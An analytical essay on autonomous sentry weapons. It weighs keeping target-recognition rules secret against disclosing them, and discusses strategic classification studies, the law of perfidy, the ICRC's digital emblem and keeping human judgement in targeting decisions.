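The classic objection to secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, the military cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. In the modern version, the enemy may know everything except the key, a short secret such as a random number. By this standard, a sentry is badly designed if it is safe only while nobody knows its decision rule.

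Defenders of secrecy can answer that a perceptual rule has no key that the deployer can change easily. One random number makes as good a key as another, so an army that loses its key can replace it in moments. The sentry's cues have to match real ambulances, and most substitute cues would identify ambulances less well. Retraining a model takes time and may not help, because models trained on similar data often misclassify the same adversarial patterns. On this view, Kerckhoffs's advice to protect only the key doesn't help a deployer who has no key and must keep the whole rule secret.

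The same fact makes it dangerous to depend on the secret. Commanders could have changed the date and place of the Normandy landings if the plan had leaked, and they needed to keep them secret only until the attack began. A recognition rule may have to stay secret for years on every machine in a fleet, and an enemy who captures one machine may learn how all the others work. Randomising the checks brings the sentry closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal, because it can select new checks at random for each vehicle, so knowing an earlier selection doesn't help an attacker.

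## The case for disclosing decision criteria

Secret criteria hinder a real ambulance crew much as they hinder an attacker. In the last section's example, the sentry checked three of ten plausible cues and held its fire if at least two matched. An attacker who faked five cues at random got through half the time. A real crew that doesn't know the rule has the same odds if its ambulance happens to show five of the ten. Even if the ambulance shows eight, the sentry will fire on it one time in fifteen.

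Supporters of disclosure argue that keeping a rule secret can make it less accurate, because honest people also guess wrongly about what the rule is. They also argue that people need to know a rule to follow it, challenge it or be deterred by it.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, start from the observation that people respond to secret rules as well as published ones. In Germany, for instance, members of the public donated data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring system SCHUFA. Let f be the deployer's rule and g people's guess at it. Then err(f, g) is the share of people whom f misjudges after they have changed their features to satisfy g. The price of opacity is

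err(f, g) − err(f, f)

If this is positive, the deployer would have made fewer mistakes by publishing the same rule.

A slightly wrong guess about a hidden cut-off can cause many wrong decisions, because people who change their features usually go just far enough to pass. In the earlier example of 100 deserving and 100 undeserving parties, a published cut-off of 7 made no mistakes, because every deserving party between 5 and 7 raised its score to exactly 7. Suppose the deployer hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 6.9. Only two or three parties start between 6.9 and 7, where the guess differs from the real rule. But the deserving parties below 6.9 raise their scores only to 6.9, so the rule rejects all 50 deserving parties below 7, and its error rises from zero to 25 percent. A guess of 7.1 does much less harm, because the rule wrongly rejects only the two or three deserving parties just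 above 5, who think the cut-off is out of reach.

Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the parties whose result changes when the rule is kept secret. In their model, all of these parties would pass if they knew the rule but fail when they have to guess it. Secrecy therefore creates a mistake for each party in the set that deserves to pass and corrects one for each party that doesn't. It can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes, so it must create more than it corrects whenever the enlargement set, as a share of the population, is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

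The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that hiding the rule reduces errors. Suppose the deployer ignores gaming and publishes a cut-off of 5, which lets in 50 undeserving parties. If it hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 4.9, those 50 fall just short and the rule makes no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues found a negative price in one of their simulations, and it stayed negative even as people saw more examples of the rule's decisions.

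One study tested the effect of disclosure on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a site where people lend to one another. It used six features that borrowers can change, such as the amount they ask for, to predict whether Prosper had given a request a good credit grade. A simple rule was right 84 percent of the time when borrowers did not game it. The study then simulated borrowers who changed their features to get a better result, and judged them with the gaming-resistant method of Hardt and colleagues. As long as borrowers knew the rule this method produced, it was about as accurate as the simple rule had been without gaming. When each borrower had to infer the rule from a few past decisions, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 past decisions to learn from, the loss was still about 4 points.

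Honest borrowers suffered much of the harm. When they had few decisions to learn from, the rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have approved if they had known the criteria. People with few or unrepresentative contacts on the site's social network were especially likely to guess the criteria badly. In one simulated case, the rule would have approved a borrower's original application, but she changed it because most of her contacts had been unsuccessful, and the rule rejected her.

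This comparison is biased towards disclosure in one respect, because the rule's designers set a high bar in the expectation of well-informed gaming, and badly informed borrowers could not reach it. A lender that planned to keep its rule secret might set a lower bar. Ghalme and colleagues show that a deployer who knew exactly how people would respond to a hidden rule could allow for their response. But that deployer would have to predict what people will believe about the rule as well as what they can change, and publishing the rule removes the need to predict their beliefs.

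### When the rule keeps changing

A deployer that learns from its mistakes keeps changing its rule, and people who can't see the current version may respond to an old one. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a deployer that judges people one at a time and finds out after each decision whether it was right. Each person responds to a weighted average of past rules. The most recent rule has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. A higher γ means people have a longer memory.

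Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Suppose an ambulance crew can fly a flag or light a beacon, but not both. The sentry has long accepted flags, but the deployer switches to beacons because attackers have started copying the flags. After n vehicles have arrived under the new rule, the old one still makes up a share γⁿ of the average. Crews keep flying flags until that share drops below one half, so the first seven crews get it wrong when γ is 0.9, and the first 69 do when γ is 0.99. If the deployer announces the switch, even the first crew will light its beacon.

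In other cases, the number of mistakes grows by a factor of k_in, the largest number of different starting appearances that people can change into the same final one. If vehicles that started with a flag, with a beacon and with neither can all turn up as plain white vans, k_in is at least 3. People who misjudge the rule may make changes that don't help them. When the deployer misjudges a white van, it finds out that the decision was wrong but not how the van originally looked, so it learns less from the mistake. Shao and colleagues found the same factor with a published rule when people who had no chance of passing changed their features anyway, so secrecy is not the only cause.

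These are worst-case results for a deployer who does not randomise. If there are only a few candidate rules, a cautious deployer can keep its mistakes roughly proportional to the number of rules, however long people's memories are. The model also assumes that some fixed rule would make no mistakes if people responded to it. There may be no such rule at the camp gate, where an attacker may be able to copy everything a medic can show.

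### Rules that people can follow and check

The sentry is supposed to protect the ambulance crew, which a count of its mistakes leaves out. If the deployer keeps a cue secret, medics cannot deliberately show it. An army could tell its own medics in confidence, but the sentry must also spare enemy medics, village ambulances and soldiers who want to surrender. Telling all of them would largely end the secrecy, but if none of them is told, a soldier trying to surrender may wave a white cloth at a sentry that is looking for raised hands and a weapon on the ground.

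The value of secrecy depends on how many vehicles are hostile. Suppose ambulance crews and attackers can each show five of the ten cues while the rule is secret, and both can show the right two once it is public. Secrecy then stops half the attackers, but the sentry also fires on half the ambulances. If one vehicle in a hundred is hostile and the rest are ambulances, secrecy is worthwhile only if letting an attacker through is more than 99 times as bad as firing on an ambulance. The case for secrecy is stronger if publication would attract more attackers, or if attackers can show more cues than real crews can.

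A published rule can also make a cue more informative. Suppose the sentry treats any vehicle that crosses a line 200 metres away as a threat. Ten drivers in a thousand are attackers, and they always cross the line. If the line is unmarked and a tenth of innocent drivers cross it by accident, only about 9 percent of those who cross are attackers. If a sign reduces accidental crossings to one innocent driver in a thousand, the figure rises to about 91 percent. The sign may also deter some attackers, which a secret line cannot do.

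Outsiders can find faults in a published rule before it hurts anyone. A charity that reads the two-out-of-three rule might point out that its ambulances have no transponders and that dust often covers their markings. The army may not have tested for this. If the sentry fires on an ambulance, investigators can compare its action with the rule and work out whether the machine malfunctioned or the rule was bad.

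A court or a group of inspectors could sometimes review a secret rule without publishing it in full. This would help with Cofone and Strandburg's worry that decision makers use secrecy to hide weak cues. But an ambulance driver would still not know what to show at the gate.

Publishing the criteria still gives opponents information they can exploit. The Marines in Marjah described fighters who understood a restriction and used it to escape. Several proposals are therefore designed to give honest people the information they need while revealing as little as possible to opponents.

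### Publishing principles but not thresholds

A deployer can disclose which cues count and in which direction while hiding the exact cut-off. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies this for people who change their features only if they are sure of passing. It proves that hiding the cut-off within a published range has the same effect as making gaming harder. Hiding it can discourage gaming, but cannot make the rule more accurate than the best rule would be without gaming.

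In the scoring example, the deployer could set the cut-off at 6 and announce only that it lies between 6 and 7. Cautious parties would aim for 7, which is worthwhile only for those with true scores above 5. This would sort everyone correctly, but so would publishing a cut-off of 7, with no greater burden on the deserving parties.

Keeping a threshold secret does the least harm when honest people can easily stay well clear of it. A navy could tell fishing boats to stay 500 metres from its warships without revealing the shorter distance at which it opens fire. Fishermen could then stay safe without knowing the real limit. This doesn't work for a cue that is either present or absent, such as a marking, because a crew with the wrong marking can't make itself safer by displaying more of it.

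### Releasing a set of possible rules

The deployer can also publish several rules and say that it will use one of them. Hikri and Rosenfeld describe a firm that tells job applicants their interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are good at both have little to do, but those good at only one must learn the other or risk failing. An army could announce that its sentry will check an ambulance's marking and either its transponder or its movement. A well-equipped crew can satisfy both versions, but an attacker who wants to be certain of passing must fake all three cues. But a crew with a broken transponder would be at risk.

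In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, a regulator limits how vague the deployer may be. On artificial data designed to illustrate the idea, a single published rule that took gaming into account was right 88.4 percent of the time. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5 percent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 percent. On American employment records with simulated responses, accuracy rose as they allowed more vagueness and then levelled off. But when they designed a rule for full disclosure and made it vague afterwards, accuracy quickly fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. A deployer who wants to be vague therefore has to design the rule and the announcement together.

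People who are willing to gamble respond differently. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and only people who start with at least 1.9 deserve to pass. Passing is worth exactly the effort of raising a score by one point. The best published cut-off is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 will then reach it, so the rule is right only 55 percent of the time.

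Suppose instead that people know the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2, and think there is a 90 percent chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 improves their chances by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1. People with at least 1.9 can reach 2 for that much effort or less, so they do, and everyone else stays below 2. If the real cut-off is 2, there are now no mistakes under the rule.

The announcement is true, but it works because most people expect the wrong cut-off, and they may stop expecting it once they compare results. It also tells them only what they already believe, so in this example silence would work just as well. Partial disclosure would help if people also thought there was an even chance of no cut-off at all. Reaching 2 would then seem worth only 0.05, so deserving people between 1.9 and 1.95 would not try to reach it. By saying that a cut-off exists, the deployer would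 help them pass without helping anyone undeserving.

A more open version is to publish the rules and the odds of using each, and hide only which rule is drawn, as in the inspection game. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested pairs of rules, each with an equal chance of being used, on housing, credit and card-fraud data with simulated gaming. At the level of gaming difficulty that most favoured the mixture, it was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single published rule. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very easy or very hard. Geary and Gouk add that people may need audits or publicly verifiable randomness to be sure that the deployer draws as announced.

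### Explaining single decisions

A bank can tell a rejected customer what would have changed the decision without publishing its rule. For example, it can tell her that she would get the loan if she cut her credit card debt by 20 percent. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) point out in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* that European Union law already requires some explanation of automated decisions. They limit how many different explanations the bank can use, because otherwise someone could pose as many different customers and reconstruct the whole rule. Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, but a simple method that adds the most useful one at each step achieves at least 63 percent of the maximum benefit to the bank.

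The bank's interests and the customer's may differ. The bank may recommend a larger change than she needs to make, because that makes her more likely to repay. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that she may also be better off in the long run. Their model assumes that a customer who follows the advice becomes as reliable as others with the same features, so it leaves out people who merely learn to look reliable. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) examines which kinds of explanation avoid leading the people who receive them into changes that harm them.

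At the camp gate, a sentry could stop a vehicle at a distance and display a message asking the driver to switch on the transponder. This would help a crew that had forgotten, but it would also tell an attacker what his disguise lacked. The message can help the crew only if the sentry's first response is to stop the vehicle or turn it back, rather than to fire.

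## The case for protecting cues by law and by authentication

Publishing a protective cue shows attackers what to copy. Armies have faced this problem since 1864, when the first Geneva Convention made the red cross the sign of military medical services. Samit D'Cunha and Mauro Vignati, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explain that the design is simple partly so that medics could reproduce it quickly in wartime with whatever they had. This simplicity also lets attackers copy it quickly.

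Many lawyers think some cues should stay this simple and public. They want to make the cues reliable by punishing people who abuse them and, more recently, by verifying who sent them.

### What counts as perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans perfidy. For example, using a fake ambulance to attack the sentry's camp would be a breach.

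To commit perfidy, attackers must invite an adversary's confidence, as they do when they paint a red cross on a truck and drive it up to a guarded gate so that the guards will trust it. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can invite the confidence of a machine.

The adversary must be confident that the law of war requires him to give protection or entitles him to receive it. Guards who see a red cross believe they must hold their fire. Soldiers who come out of a bunker after the other side promises to accept their surrender believe it must spare them, so luring them out to shoot them is also perfidy.

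The attackers must also intend to betray that confidence. A driver who wrongly thinks his supply truck counts as an ambulance has no such intent, but a driver who plans to open fire inside the camp does.

Finally, the deception must lead to an adversary's death, injury or capture. If the attackers only photograph the camp or blow up an unattended fuel tank, they have not broken Article 37.

The article's examples include pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce, to surrender, to be disabled by wounds or sickness, or to be a civilian. Another is feigning protected status with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states that are not parties to the conflict. In a 1999 legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, M. Cottier suggests that abusing a sign the two sides have agreed on might also be perfidy. The law might therefore also protect a transponder code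 that two armies agreed to use for ambulances.

### Permitted ruses

Article 37 permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an adversary or make him act recklessly. A ruse must not break any rule of the law of war or invite the adversary's confidence in legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. An inflatable tank is a lawful ruse because it makes the enemy think he has found a weapon, not someone he must spare. A patch that hides a soldier from a detector is a form of camouflage.

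Posing as a member of the enemy's forces is harder to classify. After the Second World War, Otto Skorzeny and other German soldiers stood trial for fighting in American uniforms, and the court acquitted them all without giving reasons. In commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, Cottier suggests that wearing an enemy uniform is not strictly perfidy, because the wearer doesn't claim legal protection. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) treats improper use of enemy uniforms as a separate crime. Copying the code of the deployer's own trucks to get past the sentry would be similarly hard to classify.

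### Misuse of emblems and "simple perfidy"

If guards discover the fake ambulance at the gate, Article 37 does not apply, because nobody has been killed, injured or captured. Article 38 of the same treaty closes part of this gap. It bans improper use of the red cross and other recognised emblems, signs and signals, even when nobody is harmed. For example, an army breaks this rule by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck.

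Article 38 doesn't protect every cue that an autonomous agent might use. It covers the marking that the sentry looks for, and the transponder code if the treaty recognises that signal. It doesn't cover driving like a medical convoy or wearing civilian clothes, because neither is a recognised signal. Attackers who fake only these cues break neither article if the guards stop them in time.

*Law-of-War Perfidy* (Watts, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of perfidy. "Simple perfidy" is a betrayal that fits the definition but causes none of the listed harms, "prohibited perfidy" causes them, and "grave perfidy" is the most serious form. Watts argues that states have narrowed a broad duty of good faith into a technical formula that suits courts better than soldiers.

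States outside the treaty can argue for an even narrower ban. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid treacherously killing or wounding an enemy but leave out capture, and the ICC's statute does the same. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, and the Pentagon's law of war manual describes the offence as using treachery or perfidy to kill or wound. The ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, does include capture. If attackers used a fake ambulance to take the camp's guards prisoner without hurting them, lawyers could disagree about whether this was perfidy, though it would still be misuse of the emblem.

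Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, argues that the ban on perfidy deters too little because it applies only when harm results, and he wants the law to forbid attempts as well. Guards who found rifles under the stretchers could then accuse the crew of attempted perfidy. Corn also explains why combatant immunity is too weak an incentive to fill the gap. Soldiers who distinguish themselves from civilians gain this immunity, so an enemy who captures them can't prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Members of non-state armed groups have no claim to it, so they don't risk losing it by posing as civilians.

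### Why the law permits fake tanks but not fake ambulances

Decoy tanks and fake ambulances both make the enemy suspicious of real ones, but only with ambulances does anyone's safety depend on the enemy's trust. Watts writes that a single case of abusing that trust "can permanently compromise the possibility of humanitarian exchange" between the two sides.

A few fakes can do this damage even when nearly all marked vehicles are genuine. Suppose a commander tells his guards to trust the red cross as long as no more than 2 percent of the vehicles carrying it are hostile. If 200 real ambulances arrive in a month, four fakes make the hostile share just under 2 percent, and a fifth raises it to 2.4 percent. The guards must still spare real ambulances, but they will no longer accept the marking as enough evidence that a vehicle is one. The attackers in the fifth truck keep whatever they gained,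 while the crews and patients of the 200 real ambulances suffer from the guards' distrust. The ban gives attackers a reason to consider that harm.

### How a signed marker works

Anyone who has seen a painted cross can copy it, but a signed digital marker is harder to forge because making one requires a secret number. A hospital creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret as its private key, and publishes the other as its public key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If someone changes a single letter, the check fails, and with a sound signature scheme there is no practical way to produce a new signature without the private key.

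The ICRC is developing such a marker, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), for computers that support medical and humanitarian work. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes the emblem as a short file that lists the internet addresses it protects and the times when it takes effect and expires. The emblem in one of its examples lasts about 31 days. An authority such as a government signs a second file, called an endorsement, to confirm that a public key belongs to an organisation entitled to issue emblems. The endorsement can also limit which addresses that organisation may mark and for how long.

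A military hacker about to attack a server could fetch both files. His software would check that the signatures are valid, that neither file has expired, that the server's address is on the list and that someone he trusts has endorsed the issuer. There is no universal list of trusted authorities, but he could use the keys of his own government and its allies. The check ranks an emblem on an eight-step scale, with endorsement by a trusted authority as the strongest result. Linker advises against accepting a signature from an unknown key unless the person checking can confirm the key another way. He allows for signatures from unknown keys so that a hospital can still mark its systems in an emergency.

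The person checking an emblem is often a potential attacker. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) reason in *Digital Emblems* that an attacker will look for an emblem only if the target can't fake it and looking won't warn the target, so the check must be undetectable. A hospital must also be able to remove its emblem if the emblem seems to be attracting attacks, without leaving evidence that it was ever there.

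### Where the digital emblem stands

The digital emblem was still a prototype in late 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that the ICRC presented it in Geneva on 9 July, after several national Red Cross societies had tested it, and that refining it would take several more years. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), the questions left for this phase included who would certify humanitarian organisations. On 2 November, a Chinese internet conference honoured the project as an "outstanding case", according to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026).

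The technical standard is at an early stage too. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems. Under its charter, on the page *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must agree first on requirements, then on a general design, and then on a protocol that software can follow. It planned to start the final review of the requirements in November 2025. IETF (2026) slides show that on 23 July 2026 it was still working through comments from that review and hoped to move on to the design.

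States would also have to write the emblem into the law of war. They could amend the technical annex to Additional Protocol I, which already defines a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that with either change, states' existing duty to suppress abuse of the emblems would also cover the digital version.

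None of this would yet help the sentry identify an ambulance, because the planned standard works through internet domain names. The IETF charter also excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and the short-range radio chips used in contactless cards.

### Putting a signature on a vehicle

Copying a server's emblem to another server does not protect the second server, because the emblem lists the address it covers. The same check would not work for a truck, which has no address that a sentry can read from 200 metres away. If an ambulance keeps broadcasting the same signed message, an attacker can replay it like a fixed code, because the signature will still be valid.

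The sentry could defeat recordings by sending each vehicle a new random number to sign, but an accomplice near a real ambulance could still pass the number to it and send back the answer. The crew would also learn from the exchange that someone was checking them, which the requirements for the digital emblem rule out. This may not matter at a gate where everyone knows about the sentry, but a drone looking for targets would reveal its presence by sending the number.

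Alternatively, the ambulance could broadcast a signed message with its position and the time every few seconds, and the sentry could compare the message with its radar. A recording from another place or time would not match. Fainchtein and colleagues describe a similar idea for civilian aircraft, whose emblems would include a flight plan, current location and tail number. But the ambulance's broadcasts would tell everyone within range where it was. An opponent could also feed the ambulance false satellite signals, so that it signed the wrong position and failed the check.

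### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key issued the marker and that nobody has altered it since. An endorsement also proves that an authority vouched for the issuer. Neither proves that the marked vehicle is unarmed, so an army can issue a genuine marker to a truck full of explosives. Linker's specification requires issuers to mark only systems used solely for protected purposes, but the software checking the marker can't verify that they have complied.

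D'Cunha and Vignati argue that the digital emblem should be decentralised like the painted one, so that the competent authority for each user can decide when and where to display it. The ICRC does not want an international body to approve each use. Decentralisation lets a field hospital respond quickly to danger, but it also lets a government that is willing to cheat endorse its own fakes.

Theft is another risk. An attacker who captures an ambulance may also capture its key, and can then pass as that ambulance until the marker expires or the issuer cancels it. A marker that lasts one day limits the damage, but a real crew cut off from its headquarters could lose its protection within a day.

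Diplomatic bags have a similar problem. Customs officers may not open them, and smugglers have used diplomatic markings to move drugs. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have tampered with a bag even if a record shows that it passed a digital check. They suggest adding tamper-proof packaging and a record of everyone who has handled the bag. A seal is less practical for an ambulance, because the crew has to open the doors for every patient.

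However, a signature can make cheating easier to trace. Unlike a painted cross, a signed marker links a false claim to the organisation that made it. ADEM also requires organisations to commit their main keys to public logs, so they can't later deny having used those keys. A government could still claim that someone had stolen its key, but it would then have to explain why it hadn't cancelled the key.

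### Whether a marker attracts attacks

A marker meant to stop honest enemies from attacking a hospital can also help dishonest ones find it. *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection* reported in 2022 that critics feared the emblem would identify "soft targets". Responding to a similar concern, Gisel told Swissinfo that some people in the 1860s might have feared that enemies would attack marked ambulances more often, but that the opposite happened.

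This is some evidence that markings can help, but soldiers in the 1860s had to be close enough to see the cross. A cheap receiver can pick up a radio beacon from far away, even in darkness or through smoke. For computers, the added danger may be smaller because attackers already find humanitarian targets without an emblem. In 2022, hackers reached ICRC servers that held the personal data of more than 515,000 people. Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation that helps protect such organisations, told Swissinfo that some of the threat comes from states that target organisations because they oppose the organisations' work. These attackers learn little from an emblem, though it might help them find servers they had missed.

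A hospital that notices the danger in time can reduce its risk by removing the emblem. But someone may already have saved a copy, and Fainchtein and colleagues warn that people could replay removed emblems.

### Weak enforcement and the gains from cheating

Sceptics doubt that any marker gives much protection when armies ignore the law behind it. ICRC's *Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement issues solemn appeal* (2026) reports that the Movement appealed on 2 December 2026 for the rules of war to be upheld. But D'Cunha argues in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 Modern Warfare Timeless Emblems* that the painted emblem has largely worked for 160 years and that violations make headlines because they are exceptional. News coverage can't settle this, since journalists rarely report cases where the emblem was respected.

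Courts have seldom applied the ban on perfidy. A 2002 commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network found no international case law on the crime of treacherous killing or wounding in civil wars. The network's examples from national courts include a 1972 Nigerian ruling that rebels must not pose as civilians while fighting.

Rare punishment makes deterrence much harder. In the earlier example of the copied marker, a penalty of 20 meant soldiers had to check only 30 percent of marked vehicles. If courts punish only one in ten of the drivers caught, the expected penalty falls to 2, and soldiers have to check 75 percent.

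Supporters of the law can reply that armies can discipline their own soldiers, so punishment doesn't depend only on courts. Better records could also help prosecutors when someone attacks a marked hospital. Fainchtein and colleagues describe three levels of proof: that the attacker could have found and verified the emblem, that he retrieved it, and that he verified it. If attackers can check for the emblem without leaving a trace, only the first level can be proved, because an attacker can later claim that he never checked.

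The hardest cases are groups that gain more from cheating than they lose. Suppose one successful fake is worth 100 to an army, and the enemy's respect for the red cross is worth 2 a day to the army's wounded. If cheating ends that respect, the army gains overall only if the war lasts less than 50 more days. An army that expects a long war has a good reason to obey even without courts, but one close to defeat has less reason, and a group with no ambulances loses nothing if the enemy stops respecting the red cross.

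Authentication could help most against such a group, because no authority that the deployer trusts will endorse its key, so it would have to steal an endorsed one. But authentication works only if the sentry stops accepting painted crosses on their own, and many honest crews may have nothing else. Duguin warns that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt the digital emblem. The law protects medical vehicles because of the work they do, so a village ambulance with no digital marker is still protected. The sentry can stop the ambulance for inspection, but it can't treat the missing signature as permission to fire.

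## The case for leaving the judgement to people

When the sentry stops an ambulance that has no digital marker, a soldier has to walk out and look inside. Some critics of autonomous weapons would leave every judgement about protected status to a person. The machine would report what it detects, such as engine heat, a red cross and a transponder code, and a soldier would decide whether the vehicle was really an ambulance and whether to fire.

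### People as a safeguard

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue from the difference between human and machine mistakes. Researchers slightly altered pictures of school buses, and an image classifier labelled them ostriches. A human operator would never make this mistake, because such alterations barely change what a person sees. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the light on a stop sign. People could hardly see the difference, but an AI system read the sign as a 30 mph speed limit. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a person with real control over an attack acts as a "fail-safe".

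Requiring a person's agreement before a weapon fires can prevent errors even if people are less accurate than machines, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model mistakes one ambulance in 50 for an armed vehicle, a soldier mistakes one in 20, and the automated sentry fires only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, it will fire on one ambulance in 1,000.

The ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Amoroso and colleagues point out that, under such a ban, these weapons could only advise a human operator. Inspectors would struggle to enforce this limit, because they can't see from outside whether a person or the software chose a target, and an army could change the software after an inspection. Amoroso and colleagues therefore favour a proposal that weapons automatically record the operator's part in each attack. An international body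 could ask for the records if it had good evidence that a weapon had acted alone.

### Recognising surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that surrender is especially hard for machines to recognise. The law forbids attacking a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. A machine may be able to detect a soldier, but it is harder to tell that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands. The signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow thinks the machine has to recognise what the soldier intends. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, and to show the enemy this so clearly that missing it would be unreasonable.

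DCAF, a Geneva organisation that works on the governance of armed forces, shows why context matters in a training exercise from *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*. Forty soldiers lay down their weapons and walk towards an enemy trench. When they are 50 metres away, twenty start running. They may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire. DCAF advises the defenders to consider whether anyone had told the soldiers to walk slowly. Even if the runners are attacking, the defenders have to judge the other twenty separately.

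Opponents can also fake surrender. If a weapon spares everyone who raises his hands, soldiers can do so whenever it approaches and start fighting again when it leaves. A weapon that detected the trick would still have to work out whether the same soldiers meant it the next time. Sparrow adds that soldiers may surrender sincerely to a machine that can't take prisoners, wait a reasonable time for someone to collect them, and then lawfully rejoin the fight if nobody comes. To the machine, this may look much like a fake surrender.

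Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that the law concerns what soldiers do, not what they think. Soldiers surrender through a few recognised actions, such as laying down their arms and raising their hands. The enemy must then spare them, even if he suspects a trick, until they do something hostile. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, December 2025) agrees and reports that some autonomous systems can already recognise these gestures. It adds that the duty to recognise when an enemy is out of the fight depends on the information available. A soldier clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but the pilot of a fast jet can't, so the law expects less of the pilot.

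This is a good answer for standard gestures, but it doesn't help a machine interpret the twenty runners. Heller accepts that people would do better in some ambiguous cases, such as children playing with realistic toy guns. He argues that people have no clear advantage in recognising fake surrender, since fighters have fooled human enemies for centuries by feigning protected status. That history shows that people can be fooled, but it doesn't show whether machines would be fooled more often, and Heller says there is no obvious way to compare the two.

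### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, but people were flying the drones. DCAF describes the procedure of a Ukrainian project called "I Want to Live". A soldier contacts a hotline and receives instructions and coordinates. He goes to the agreed place, waits for a drone and raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to accept his surrender, then slowly guides him to Ukrainian troops. The project's spokesperson said in January 2023 that the hotline had received 200 to 300 calls a day since September. Including messages sent by other means, the project had received more than 4,000 requests to surrender.

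This procedure supplies much of the context that Sparrow thinks machines lack. The soldier has already stated his intention, so his raised hands only have to confirm it at a place the operator expects. An autonomous drone might be able to handle this kind of surrender long before it could recognise one in the middle of an attack. But some surrenders are not arranged in advance. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on an island near Kuwait City signalled their surrender to an American drone assessing bombardment damage, and ground troops later captured them.

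People can also test a surrender they doubt. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters pretended to surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack. Iraqi forces told them to come forward in small groups, and they refused. Soldiers who really wanted to surrender could easily have complied, but doing so would have spoiled the attack. A machine with a loudspeaker could give the same instruction, but it would also need to interpret the response.

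### Tired and frightened people

Sparrow describes three standards for judging a machine's ability to recognise surrender: how well soldiers actually do, how well they would do if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Heller uses the first and presents a good deal of evidence that it is low.

In one study he cites, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people who could not be positively identified as combatants. In another, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects who either held a gun or were trying to surrender. Anxiety nearly doubled their mistakes, and they shot almost one surrendering suspect in five.

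People are also vulnerable to the order in which they receive evidence. In experiments, operators of the American Patriot air defence system watched aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of whether they were friendly. The operators made more mistakes when the misleading signs came early, because they gave too much weight to their first impression. An opponent who controls when a false cue appears could exploit this. Experience may not help much. In another study, naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations, and experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

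Heller therefore wants people to make the important decisions before a battle, when they program and activate the weapon. He calls this "meaningful human certification". People would have more time and less fear at that stage, but they would also be fixing the rule in advance, which an opponent could study and exploit. Most of Heller's evidence concerns how badly people perform under pressure, not how well a machine would perform against someone trying to deceive it.

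### Over-reliance on machine advice

A person who approves a machine's recommendations may not be checking them. Heller cites research on automation complacency, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. It affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. Warning people that the machine might be wrong doesn't prevent it. Complacency gets worse when people have several tasks at once or when the machine is more reliable. A soldier who has seen the sentry identify 1,000 vehicles correctly is less likely to question the next one, even if an attacker has disguised it.

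Too little trust in a machine can be as dangerous as too much. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but the crew ignored this and treated the plane as a descending attacker.

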